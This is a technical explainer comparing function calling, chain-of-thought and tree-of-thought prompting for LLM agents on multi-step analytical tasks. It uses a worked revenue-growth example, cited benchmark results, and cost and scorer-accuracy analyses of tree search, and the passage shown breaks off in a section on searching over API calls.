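# Function calling compared with chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompting for LLM agents on multi-step analytical tasks

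## The strategies and a task to compare them on

Function calling, chain-of-thought prompting and tree-of-thought prompting are techniques for helping a large language model solve problems that take several steps. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its intermediate steps in ordinary text before its answer. In tree-of-thought prompting, it proposes several possible next steps, scores them, and expands or abandons each branch. In function calling, it can reply with a structured message that names a function and its arguments, and outside software runs the function and returns the result. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the chain-of-thought method, and *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) added the search over branches. Function calling is now a standard feature of commercial model APIs.

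Developers can combine these techniques, although comparisons often treat them as alternatives. Each technique bundles several decisions that a developer could make separately.

### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, pieces of text that are usually a word or part of a word. It writes them one at a time, from left to right, and cannot change earlier ones. The *prompt* is the text the model starts from, including the question and any instructions, solved examples and descriptions of available functions. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the function descriptions go into the model's instructions in a syntax the model was trained on, and developers pay for them as input tokens.

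An *elicitation strategy* is a way of prompting or equipping a model to draw out what it can do on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several, including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a Python interpreter, and generating several answers and choosing the best. None of these requires retraining the model.

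A *schema* formally describes the fields and types that an output, or a function's arguments, must have. For example, it might require a "region" field that holds one of three names and a "total" field that holds a number.

An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent more strictly, as a system that makes plans, adapts over multiple steps with uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its environment with little or no human oversight. The *scaffold* is the software that runs the loop. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as the layer that mediates between the model and the outside world and structures the model's reasoning and planning.

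### The revenue task

A task is multi-step when later steps need the results of earlier ones. In this report, it is analytical when its answer can be checked and follows from data by lookup, calculation or inference. HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, fits this description. So does GAIA, a benchmark of 466 assistant tasks that call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Writing a short story does not fit, because there is no answer to check.

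An invented company has three regions. From last year to this year, revenue rose from 40 to 46 million in North, from 80 to 88 million in South, and from 25 to 30 million in West. Which region grew fastest, and what would this year's total have been if all three had grown at that rate?

North grew by 15%, South by 10% and West by 20%, so West grew fastest. At West's rate, last year's total of 145 would have grown to 145 × 1.2 = 174. The actual total this year was 164.

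The arithmetic is easy, but a solver can go wrong in two places. The first mistake is to pick South as the fastest-growing region because it had the largest increase in money, although its growth rate was the slowest. Applying South's 10% to last year's total gives 159.5, which is less than the company actually earned, so it cannot be what the company would have earned if every region had matched the fastest one. The second mistake is to apply West's 20% to this year's total, which already includes a year of growth. That gives 196.8. A wrong answer therefore often shows which step failed.

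### The same task under each strategy

**Examples only.** In *in-context learning* the prompt contains a few solved problems of the same kind, and the model imitates them without any retraining. If the examples show only questions and answers, the model's whole output might be:

> West; 174

Wei and colleagues call this standard prompting and use it as their baseline. The model has to reach its answer without writing down any intermediate steps. If the output were "West; 170", a reader could not tell whether the model added the three regions incorrectly or made a multiplication error.

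**Chain-of-thought.** Here the model writes its steps first:

> North grew by 6 on 40, which is 15%. South grew by 8 on 80, which is 10%. West grew by 5 on 25, which is 20%. West grew fastest. Last year's total was 40 + 80 + 25 = 145. At 20% growth it would have become 145 × 1.2 = 174.

Each step is now text that the model can read when it writes the next one. The original method combined chain-of-thought with in-context learning. Wei and colleagues gave the model solved problems with the steps written out, eight problems for most of their arithmetic tests, and the model then wrote steps for the new question. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these methods, distinguishes the steps in the examples, which belong to other problems and only show a pattern, from the steps the model writes, which lead from the new question to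 its answer.

Developers have since moved much of this into training. They train a *reasoning model* to write a long reasoning trace, often hidden from the user, before the visible answer. Some companies call the trace *extended thinking*. Such a model may show only "West; 174" after several hundred tokens of reasoning.

**Tree-of-thought.** A search program now calls the model repeatedly, sometimes to propose steps and sometimes to score them. A run on the revenue task could look like this:

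| Step | Proposed thought | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fastest region | Compare the increases: 6, 8 and 5, so South | impossible |
| Find the fastest region | Divide each increase by last year's revenue: 15%, 10% and 20%, so West | sure |
| Find the total | Raise this year's total by 20%: 164 × 1.2 = 196.8 | impossible |
| Find the total | Raise last year's total by 20%: 145 × 1.2 = 174 | sure |

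The labels "sure" and "impossible" come from the prompts that Yao, Yu and colleagues wrote for a number puzzle. Both classic mistakes appear among the proposals, and the search drops them, but this depends on the scoring, which the same model does. A model that would answer that South grew fastest may well mark that branch "sure". The revenue task also leaves little to search, since there is only one sensible path for anyone who knows what a growth rate is.

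**Function calling.** The developer supplies two functions, `percent_change` and `calculate`, each with a schema for its arguments. The model's output is then a *function call*, also known as a tool call:

```json
{"name": "percent_change",
 "arguments": {"before": [40, 80, 25], "after": [46, 88, 30]}}
```

The developer's software runs the function and sends back 15, 10 and 20. The model makes another call:

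```json
{"name": "calculate",
 "arguments": {"expression": "(40 + 80 + 25) * 1.2"}}
```

The software returns 174, and the model writes a sentence with the answer. OpenAI describes the same cycle in general terms. The developer sends a request that includes the tools, the model responds with a call, and the developer executes it and sends the result in a new request. The model then either gives a final response or makes more calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own."

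The model still has to choose the function, pick the right numbers and put them in the right places. If it had sent `164 * 1.2`, the calculator would have returned 196.8 without raising an error.

By default, the model decides whether to call a function. *Forced function calling* is an API setting that requires it to respond with a call. In *direct function calling*, the model makes calls without being asked to write out its reasoning first. In *programmatic tool calling*, it writes a script that calls the functions, instead of a separate JSON message for each call. For the revenue task, one short script could compute the three rates, find the largest and apply it to the total.

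**Reasoning and calls together.** If the revenue figures are in a database and not in the prompt, chain-of-thought alone cannot solve the task, because the model cannot get the figures by reasoning. An agent in the style of *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) alternates text and actions. It writes that it needs both years' figures for every region, and calls a lookup function. After reading the figures, it writes that it should compare rates, not amounts, and calls `percent_change`. It then notes that the 20% applies to last year's total, and calls `calculate`.

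A *ReAct agent* writes its reasoning in text before each action. *ReAct* creates its comparison prompts by deleting parts of the full ones. Removing the actions and their results leaves chain-of-thought prompting, while removing the written thoughts leaves a prompt with only actions and their results.

### How much reasoning, what form, who calculates

Each of these runs settles how much the model reasons before answering, what form its output must take, and who does the calculation. People often confuse these choices because popular strategies settle them in bundles. The revenue task makes it possible to pull them apart, with the help of one more function. Call it `submit_answer`. It takes a region and a total, records them, and does nothing else:

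```json
{"name": "submit_answer",
 "arguments": {"region": "West", "total": 174}}
```

This is technically a function call, but the model calculated 174 itself, without outside software, and the schema only set the format of the reply. Anthropic lists a guaranteed output format and access to outside data as separate reasons to use tools, and a developer may want only one of them.

| Run on the revenue task | Reasoning before the answer | Form of the output | Who calculates |
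|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | None in writing | Short text | The model |
| Chain-of-thought | One line of steps | Free text | The model |
| Tree-of-thought | Competing steps, with scores | Text that a search program reads | The model |
| Forced `submit_answer` | None in writing, unless the model has a reasoning trace | JSON that fits a schema | The model |
| `percent_change` and `calculate` | None required | JSON calls, then free text | Outside software |
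| ReAct agent with the same functions | Text before each call | Free text and calls | Outside software |

Comparing chain-of-thought with direct calls to `percent_change` and `calculate` changes three things at once, because the calls add a calculator, remove the written reasoning and require JSON. The calculator could explain a win for the calls, and the missing reasoning or the JSON format could explain a loss. Identical JSON answers can also come from very different amounts of reasoning, since a reasoning model may work through the whole problem in its trace before writing any JSON.

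Careful experiments vary the choices one at a time. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models with and without a thinking phase, with and without prompt instructions about format, and with and without *constrained decoding*, which blocks every token that would break the required format. Their baseline was a *free-form answer*, ordinary text with no required format. The *format penalty*, which they call the format tax, is accuracy with free-form answers minus accuracy under a required format, in percentage points. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions like the revenue task right in free text, and 74 right as JSON, has a format penalty of 6 points. They also tried *two-pass formatting*, in which the model answers in free text and then converts the answer to the required format in a separate step. The final answer still follows the schema, but the model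 doesn't have to follow it while reasoning. On the revenue task, the model would write the chain-of-thought paragraph above and then make the `submit_answer` call from it.

Function calling also depends on whether the functions themselves are written correctly. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a capable builder wrote scaffolds that helped weaker models, over 72 runs. The gains were large and reliable overall. Most of the remaining variation came from strategies that handed the work to a fixed solver program, where one programming error could lower the result on an entire benchmark. A `percent_change` function that divides by the wrong year, for instance, would get nearly every percentage wrong, while a model that is bad at percentages would get only some of them wrong.

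### Why the strategy matters to evaluators

An evaluator who tests a model on the revenue task using only the examples-only prompt may record a failure that one written line of working would have prevented. The AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, where underestimating a model is the more serious mistake. It cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

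Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much the scaffold affects an agent's score by running five models from three companies through three scaffolds on the same GAIA questions. One scaffold was a ReAct agent, another wrote a full plan and then carried it out, and a third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold, and GPT-5.5's by 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. The ReAct agent also had a somewhat different set of tools, so part of the difference may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffolds organised the reasoning. Starace also cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software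 repair tasks, under low elicitation and 62.2% under high.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* gives some reason to hope that a poor choice of strategy will matter less as models improve. Scaffolds helped most where the model made errors that could be corrected, and stronger models made fewer of them. Starace had predicted the same pattern but did not find it. On the harder GAIA questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds. Both results make sense if a scaffold's benefit depends on how many fixable errors the model still makes on the task. A better model on a harder task could then lose as much from a poor strategy as before.

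Output form can also distort a score, sometimes more than the scaffold does. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on safety benchmarks and found that moving the same items between multiple-choice and open-ended form changed measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 points, while putting the models in a ReAct scaffold changed the pooled score by less than one point. The two forms were scored differently, so the gap reflects the whole measuring procedure and does not show that the models became safer or less safe. Another scaffold changed the output form too. It split each question among several model calls and silently dropped the multiple-choice options from most of them, which made those calls open-ended. Pooled measured safety fell by 7.3 points.

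## Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt

Few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, means putting solved problems in the prompt. A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot.

Suppose a developer wants help with the revenue task and writes an example about a bakery with two shops. In standard prompting the example's answer is only "Harbour; 72". In chain-of-thought prompting the answer comes with its working:

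> Harbour grew from 20 to 24, which is 20%. Station grew from 40 to 44, which is 10%. Harbour grew faster. Last year's total was 60, and at 20% growth it would have become 72.

A model that reads this before the revenue question tends to write the same kind of sentences about North, South and West.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) showed that a model can be prompted to write out its reasoning steps without worked examples, by adding "Let's think step by step" after the question. The method calls the model twice. In the first call, the model writes its reasoning. In the second, it receives the question, its reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and a program extracts the first number that follows. Few-shot prompts don't need the second call because their examples already show the model how to end its answer.

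### Why writing the steps helps

A model's output is a chain of conditional choices. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens the model writes, then

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

To answer the revenue question immediately, a model has to get to 174 from the question alone. If it writes "145 × 1.2" first, only one multiplication is left. Mistakes also carry forward. If the model wrongly writes that South grew fastest, the rest of the chain will probably use 10%.

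Writing out steps also lets the model do more computation on the problem, because it does roughly the same amount for each token it generates.

Wei and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. In one variant, the model wrote only a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. The dots added tokens but no reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same as under standard prompting. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. Writing only an equation helped little on GSM8K, although it did help on problems of one or two steps, where the equation is easy to derive from the question. Extra tokens seem to help only when they hold intermediate results and come before the answer.

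### The 2022 results

Eight worked examples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and did worse than with standard prompting. Gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. They were larger on harder problems, and the effect on single-step problems was tiny or negative.

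Kojima and colleagues ran the same OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, with and without examples and with and without steps:

| Prompt | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| Eight examples with steps, plus the instruction | 92.8 | 51.5 |

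On the GSM8K math problems, eight examples without written steps raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while an instruction to reason step by step, with no examples, raised it by 30. Most of the gain people had credited to worked examples came from the written steps.

In the same experiments, the instruction's apparent 42-point gain on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, came from how the program collected the answers. Accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with one phrase for extracting the final answer. With a different phrase, it was 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it, neither much better than guessing. On CommonsenseQA, another test of everyday knowledge, the instruction lowered the score slightly.

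### Mostly a gain on maths and logic

Researchers went on to use chain-of-thought for nearly everything, and Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked whether the results justified this in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They screened 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought with direct answers, spread across 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without.

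Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Few-shot and zero-shot chain-of-thought performed similarly. The most useful null result for analytical work may be on MuSiQue, where chain-of-thought brought no overall improvement. Its questions take several steps, combining facts from several passages, but involve almost no calculation.

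Sprague and colleagues studied how step-by-step reasoning helps by separating planning from execution. For maths problems, the model first wrote a plan as a Python program, then either stated the answer straight from the plan or worked through the plan in text. On many datasets, most of the gain came from working through the plan, and little came from having one.

On the revenue task, the plan is to compare growth rates and apply the largest to last year's total, and the execution is the arithmetic. The finding gives good reason to expect written steps to prevent errors in calculating 145 × 1.2, but less reason to expect them to correct a model that mistakes the biggest increase in money for the fastest growth.

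Chain-of-thought prompting uses more computation than a direct answer, and the researchers point out that a fair comparison would give both the same computation budget.

### Five prompts on data structures

Averages over many benchmarks don't show how much the best prompt depends on the model. In *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on data structures, the ways programs organize stored information. In a typical problem, the model receives a list of insertions and deletions and must give the structure's final state. A program computes the correct result, and the model scores only if its answer matches exactly.

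The experiment tested five prompts on ordinary instruction-tuned models but not on the reasoning models. The first added no strategy, the second gave three examples with answers only, the third gave a single worked example, and the fourth added "Let's think step by step". Every answer had to follow a JSON schema, and the fifth prompt, called Stepwise, added a field for steps to that schema.

The table covers three of the structures. A hashmap stores key-value pairs in numbered buckets, a trie stores words in a tree where words with the same beginning share a branch, and a suffix tree indexes every ending of a string. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the "no strategy" scores match the benchmark's results for short inputs of five to ten items.

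| Model and structure | No strategy | Three answer-only examples | One worked example | "Step by step" | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, hashmap | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1, trie | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1, suffix tree | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hashmap | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trie | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
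| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suffix tree | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3, hashmap | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3, trie | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3, suffix tree | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

For GPT-4.1, the bare instruction beat the worked example on both tries and suffix trees. For the other two models, the worked example was the best prompt for suffix trees by a wide margin. That makes sense if training text rarely spells out how to build a suffix tree. The models needed little help with familiar structures such as arrays.

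In the trie row, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.89 with the plain prompt and almost zero with every prompting strategy. A reader choosing a prompt from the average scores would not expect this, because the plain prompt did worst on average.

The comparison may also be unfair to the plain prompt. Only that prompt contained the sentence "No additional text needed", which discouraged the model from writing out its working. Dropping that sentence could explain some of the improvement on hashmaps, where even answer-only examples raised every model's score to 1.00.

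On short inputs, the reasoning models did not need worked examples or step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 1.00 on hashmaps, 0.97 on tries and 1.00 on suffix trees.

### When the model already reasons

GPT-5's scores leave it unclear what a chain-of-thought prompt can add to a model that has already learned to reason at length. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, 2025) tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 25 times under each prompt.

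Telling models without built-in reasoning to "think step by step," rather than to answer directly, raised average performance by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4o-mini, the gain was 4.4% and not statistically significant. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini improved by about 3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 3.3% worse, and responses took 20% to 80% longer.

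Average scores didn't fully show the effect of step-by-step reasoning, even for the older models. The researchers also counted how many questions a model got right in all 25 attempts. Gemini 1.5 Pro did 17.2% worse on that count when it reasoned step by step, because the longer answers sometimes went wrong on questions it otherwise always got right. An evaluator who asks each question once would miss this.

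The measured benefit of "Think step by step" also depends on the baseline. When the researchers gave no instruction about how to answer, many of the models wrote out some reasoning anyway. Part of the gain over "answer directly" in such studies therefore comes from that instruction making the models perform worse.

Worked examples have lost value as well. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that they no longer improved the reasoning of recent models such as Qwen2.5 and mainly showed them what format to use. They still helped weaker or older models, including LLaMA2-7B. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that examples taken from the benchmark's own dataset significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models. The proposed explanation is that examples guide a model but also distract it, because it has to match their style and format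 while solving the problem. A model that doesn't need the guidance would only be distracted.

Few-shot chain-of-thought has long been the default baseline in comparisons. If it now holds strong models back, a new method can look good simply because the baseline is bad.

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) concluded that in-context learning improves reasoning models and reduces overthinking, although DeepSeek's researchers had warned that worked examples might hurt their model. The paper dates from March 2025, when reasoning models were new, and the disagreement may be due to the models and examples each group used.

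Studies also disagree about how much the prompt's wording matters. Meincke and colleagues found negligible differences between versions of the step-by-step instruction. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), which covers 20 models and seven benchmarks, reported accuracy 12% to 44% higher when the prompt also gave the model an expert role, with the largest gains in arithmetic. Gains that large are hard to reconcile with the Wharton result. Still, adding a role takes little effort to test, and developers with older models have more reason to try it.

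The main control over reasoning in current models is now an effort setting rather than the prompt. All frontier models reason, and *Exstill* (2026) describes how providers sell the amount of thinking as a setting. OpenAI's setting runs from none to max, and the company bills reasoning tokens as output. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, raising the effort from 25 to 100 lifted the average over eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. That gain is larger than any the Wharton team got from the prompt on a reasoning model, so an evaluation that reports the prompt but not the effort setting omits the more important of the two.

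### Voting over many chains

A developer can have the model generate many chains instead of one longer chain. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model answer the same question 40 times, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the chains differed. A program then discarded the reasoning and returned the most common final answer.

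The vote can be right even when most chains are wrong. Suppose a weak model attempts the revenue task, and 30% of its chains end in 174 (the correct answer), 20% in 196.8 (the right rate on the wrong year's total) and 10% in 159.5 (South's rate). The other 40% contain arithmetic slips and end in many different totals. Forty chains would give on average 12 votes for 174, 8 for 196.8, 4 for 159.5, and 16 spread thinly over the rest. The vote would be right about 80% of the time, compared with 30% for a single chain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about a model that is right in 30% of its chains.

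Now suppose the mistake about the year is more tempting, so that 40% of chains make it, 35% reach the correct answer of 196.8, and 25% scatter across other answers. A vote over 40 chains is right about a third of the time, and a vote over 400 is right about one time in ten. The larger sample identifies the most common answer more reliably, and here that answer is wrong. Voting corrects random errors but not a mistake that many chains share. The guide's statement that accuracy rises steadily with the number of chains can hold for a benchmark average, but it fails on questions like this one.

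On GSM8K the vote raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gains were smaller on commonsense questions, for example from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain, but this made almost no difference because the model rated its right and wrong chains as about equally likely. They concluded that the model could not tell its good solutions from its bad ones very well, which is a problem for any method that relies on the model to grade its own steps.

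Voting needs answers that a program can compare. The revenue task qualifies if the program treats "174" and "174 million" as the same answer, but a written market analysis doesn't. Voting also multiplies the cost by the number of chains, and a better prompt may improve results more at a lower cost. He et al. tried a vote over three chains on four of their harder data structures, and it scored below a single run with "Let's think step by step" on all four. On suffix trees, the vote scored 0.31 and the single run scored 0.87.

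### What written reasoning cannot supply

A chain of thought, however long, draws only on the prompt and on what the model learned in training. The model cannot fetch revenue figures from a database this way, even if it generates several chains and takes a vote on the answer.

A chain of thought can also depart from the data in the prompt. When He and colleagues rewrote their problems as everyday stories about children queuing for ice cream or patients booking appointments, the models often produced names and times that weren't in the story.

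The arithmetic can also be wrong, because the model writes each product by predicting what text comes next, and nothing checks it. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA 137B, another Google model, and found that 46% were almost correct, with only a calculator error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. Current models make far fewer such errors, but their accuracy still falls as exact calculations get longer. Sprague and colleagues found that models usually did better when outside software executed their plans, and they called chain-of-thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such software.

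## Tree-of-thought prompting and search over several steps

A vote over many chains uses only their final answers, so a chain that goes wrong in its first line still runs to the end, and the developer pays for all of it. In tree-of-thought prompting, the model evaluates partial solutions, so a program can drop a bad start and use the remaining calls on better ones.

### The algorithm

The developer first decides what counts as one step. Yao, Yu and colleagues recommend a step small enough for the model to write several different versions, and big enough for it to judge whether a version is likely to help solve the problem. In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with + − × ÷ to make 24, a step is one line of arithmetic.

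The breadth-first version then works as follows:

1. The program starts with the question as its only partial solution.
2. The model proposes several next steps for each partial solution the program holds.
3. The model scores each extended solution, often more than once.
4. The program keeps the *b* solutions with the best scores and deletes the others.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the solutions have the planned number of steps, T. The model then writes an answer from the best one.

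Tree-of-thought prompting can generate candidates for a step by sampling the model independently, which gives enough variety when the step is a whole paragraph. Independent samples of one line of arithmetic are often identical, so the model lists several options in a single call instead. It can then score each partial solution separately or compare several and vote for the best. Voting suits qualities that are hard to rate in isolation, such as the coherence of a passage.

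The depth-first version keeps extending the most promising step. When a score falls to a set threshold, the program abandons the branch, backtracks to the previous step and tries the next option there. Breadth-first search never backtracks, so with b = 5 it permanently discards a correct start that the model ranks sixth.

### Counting the calls

Suppose the model lists k next steps in one call and scores each of them v times. The first round takes one proposing call and vk scoring calls. Each later round takes b proposing calls and bvk scoring calls. With a last call to write the answer, the total is

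(1 + b(T − 1)) × (1 + vk) + 1

For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues used three steps (T = 3), kept the five best partial solutions after each step (b = 5) and scored each candidate three times (v = 3). If the model lists ten possible next steps at a time, one puzzle takes 342 calls, with 11 to propose steps, 330 to score them and one to write the answer, compared with one call for a chain of thought. Without pruning, the program would have to score 1,110 partial solutions instead of 110. Keeping only one partial solution after each step (b = 1) reduces the total to 94 calls.

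Developers have tried to save model calls by merging branches that say nearly the same thing. Mahila, Maurya and Rafique (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested such a method on maths problems with two small Llama models. The method reached candidate answers quickly, but merging permanently discarded unexplored paths. The search could then run out of branches to expand, and a larger token budget no longer helped.

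### The original experiment

Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles in May 2023.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of thought, b = 1 | 45% |
| Tree of thought, b = 5 | 74% |

"Best of 100" counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 chains is right. On most tasks that would be an unfair advantage, because nobody knows which chain to pick. Here a few lines of code can check whether an equation uses the four numbers and equals 24, so a developer could get this result in practice.

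The search cost $0.74 per puzzle, and the 100 chains cost $0.47. The search solved puzzles that the chains missed, but its cost per solved puzzle was slightly higher, at $1.00 against $0.96. The paper's token counts for the search, 5,500 generated and 1,400 in prompts, don't fit its price. The per-token prices that fit the other methods imply about 14,000 prompt tokens, so the 1,400 is probably a misprint. The search's price includes the prompt that the model reads again at every call.

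The puzzle suits search because a player can judge a partial solution, and it is easier to tell whether three numbers can make 24 than to solve the whole puzzle. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a chain that begins with 4 + 9 = 13 is left with 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24, so no later step can save it. A chain that begins with 13 − 9 = 4 is left with 4, 4 and 10, and a player who looks a little further ahead can find (10 − 4) × 4. About 60% of GPT-4's chains had already failed after their first step.

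In the revenue task, however, to judge the step "West grew fastest, at 20%", the model has to calculate the three growth rates again, which is the same work as proposing the step.

The Game of 24 is also a small problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, count 1,536 ways to order the numbers and choose the operators, and an ordinary program could try them all. The puzzle shows that search can work, but solving it doesn't require a language model.

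The gains were small on ordinary reasoning questions. A simple version of the search raised GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, with 100 questions each. *TSLM* (2026), a paper on training models to search within their own output, also found little difference on GSM8K, where tree-of-thought scored 62.3% and a sequential method 61.6%. Its tree-of-thought baseline solved 17.0% of Game of 24 puzzles, no better than sequential methods. In a grid navigation task, the same baseline fell from 95.0% on 10 × 10 grids to 42.7% on 20 × 20 grids.

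### How good the scorer has to be

Suppose a problem has three steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A single chain gets all three right 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. Now suppose the model proposes two versions of each step and a scorer chooses one. Both versions are right 64% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, and exactly one is right the other 32% of the time. If the scorer picks the right version in that last case with probability a, the step succeeds with probability 0.64 + 0.32a.

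| Scorer picks the right version | Each step right | Whole problem right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 76.8% | 45% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 51% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 64% |
| 90% | 92.8% | 80% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 88% |

With random scoring, the search is as accurate as a single chain but uses four times as much compute, if scoring a step takes as much compute as generating one. Scoring can also be worse than random, for example when a model that mistakes South for the fastest-growing region in the revenue task scores its own steps.

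The search above writes six steps and scores six. The same compute could instead go to four complete chains and a vote over their answers. If the wrong chains all end in different answers, the vote is right about 76% of the time. The search does better only if the scorer picks the right version more than about 86% of the time.

Experiments found a similar threshold. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested search on GSM8K and on text-to-SQL, where the model turns a question about a database into a query. The text-to-SQL task is close to the revenue task with the figures in a database. They used a simulated scorer whose accuracy they could set, and compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the model writes a few complete answers and the scorer picks one. Tree search did consistently worse than re-ranking when the scorer was 80% accurate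 or less, and better when it was 90% accurate. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

They then measured how often real models scored a correct program higher than a wrong one. GPT-4-Turbo did so 93.8% of the time on GSM8K, but only about 76% of the time on the two text-to-SQL sets. The 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, which also wrote the candidate programs, did so 49% and 58% of the time on those two sets. Showing the scorer the results of running the program raised accuracy by up to 30 points on text-to-SQL. Even so, tree search gained almost nothing over re-ranking. The scorers mostly judged finished programs, because in early trials the models judged partial ones poorly.

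Yao and colleagues swapped the models in their Game of 24 search, and the results point to the proposer:

| Proposes steps | Scores steps | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues found the same with Llama and Gemma models. Using a larger model to propose steps helped a lot, but a larger scorer made little difference. With a strong proposer, search solved 33.7% of Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 3.5% for the baseline.

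This is consistent with the 90% threshold. Success also rose steadily in their experiments as they raised the accuracy of a simulated scorer, but the larger models they tried weren't much more accurate as scorers than the smaller ones. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle with only two options at each step, search was often worse than chain-of-thought and did better only with a very accurate scorer.

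Scoring errors also hurt a search that otherwise works. On 5 × 5 crosswords, Yao and colleagues' depth-first search got 60% of words right, against 15.6% for chain-of-thought, and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. GPT-4 sometimes judged a correct entry impossible because the word was rare. For example, it took "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search reached the solutions to three puzzles it had missed, but the share of correct words fell to 41.5%. Removing backtracking cut that share to 20%.

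### Searching over function calls

Function calls give the scorer information beyond the model's own assessment. For example, a database returns rows or an error message, and the model can read the result before deciding whether to continue.

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, built tasks from 16,464 real web APIs and had ChatGPT search depth-first over the calls. There was no separate scorer. The model could call an extra function to give up on a branch. The program then returned to an earlier point, showed the model what it had already tried there and prompted it to try something different.

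They compared the search with a ReAct agent, and with the same agent run repeatedly until it had cost as much as the search. The repeated runs counted as passing a task if any one of them passed.

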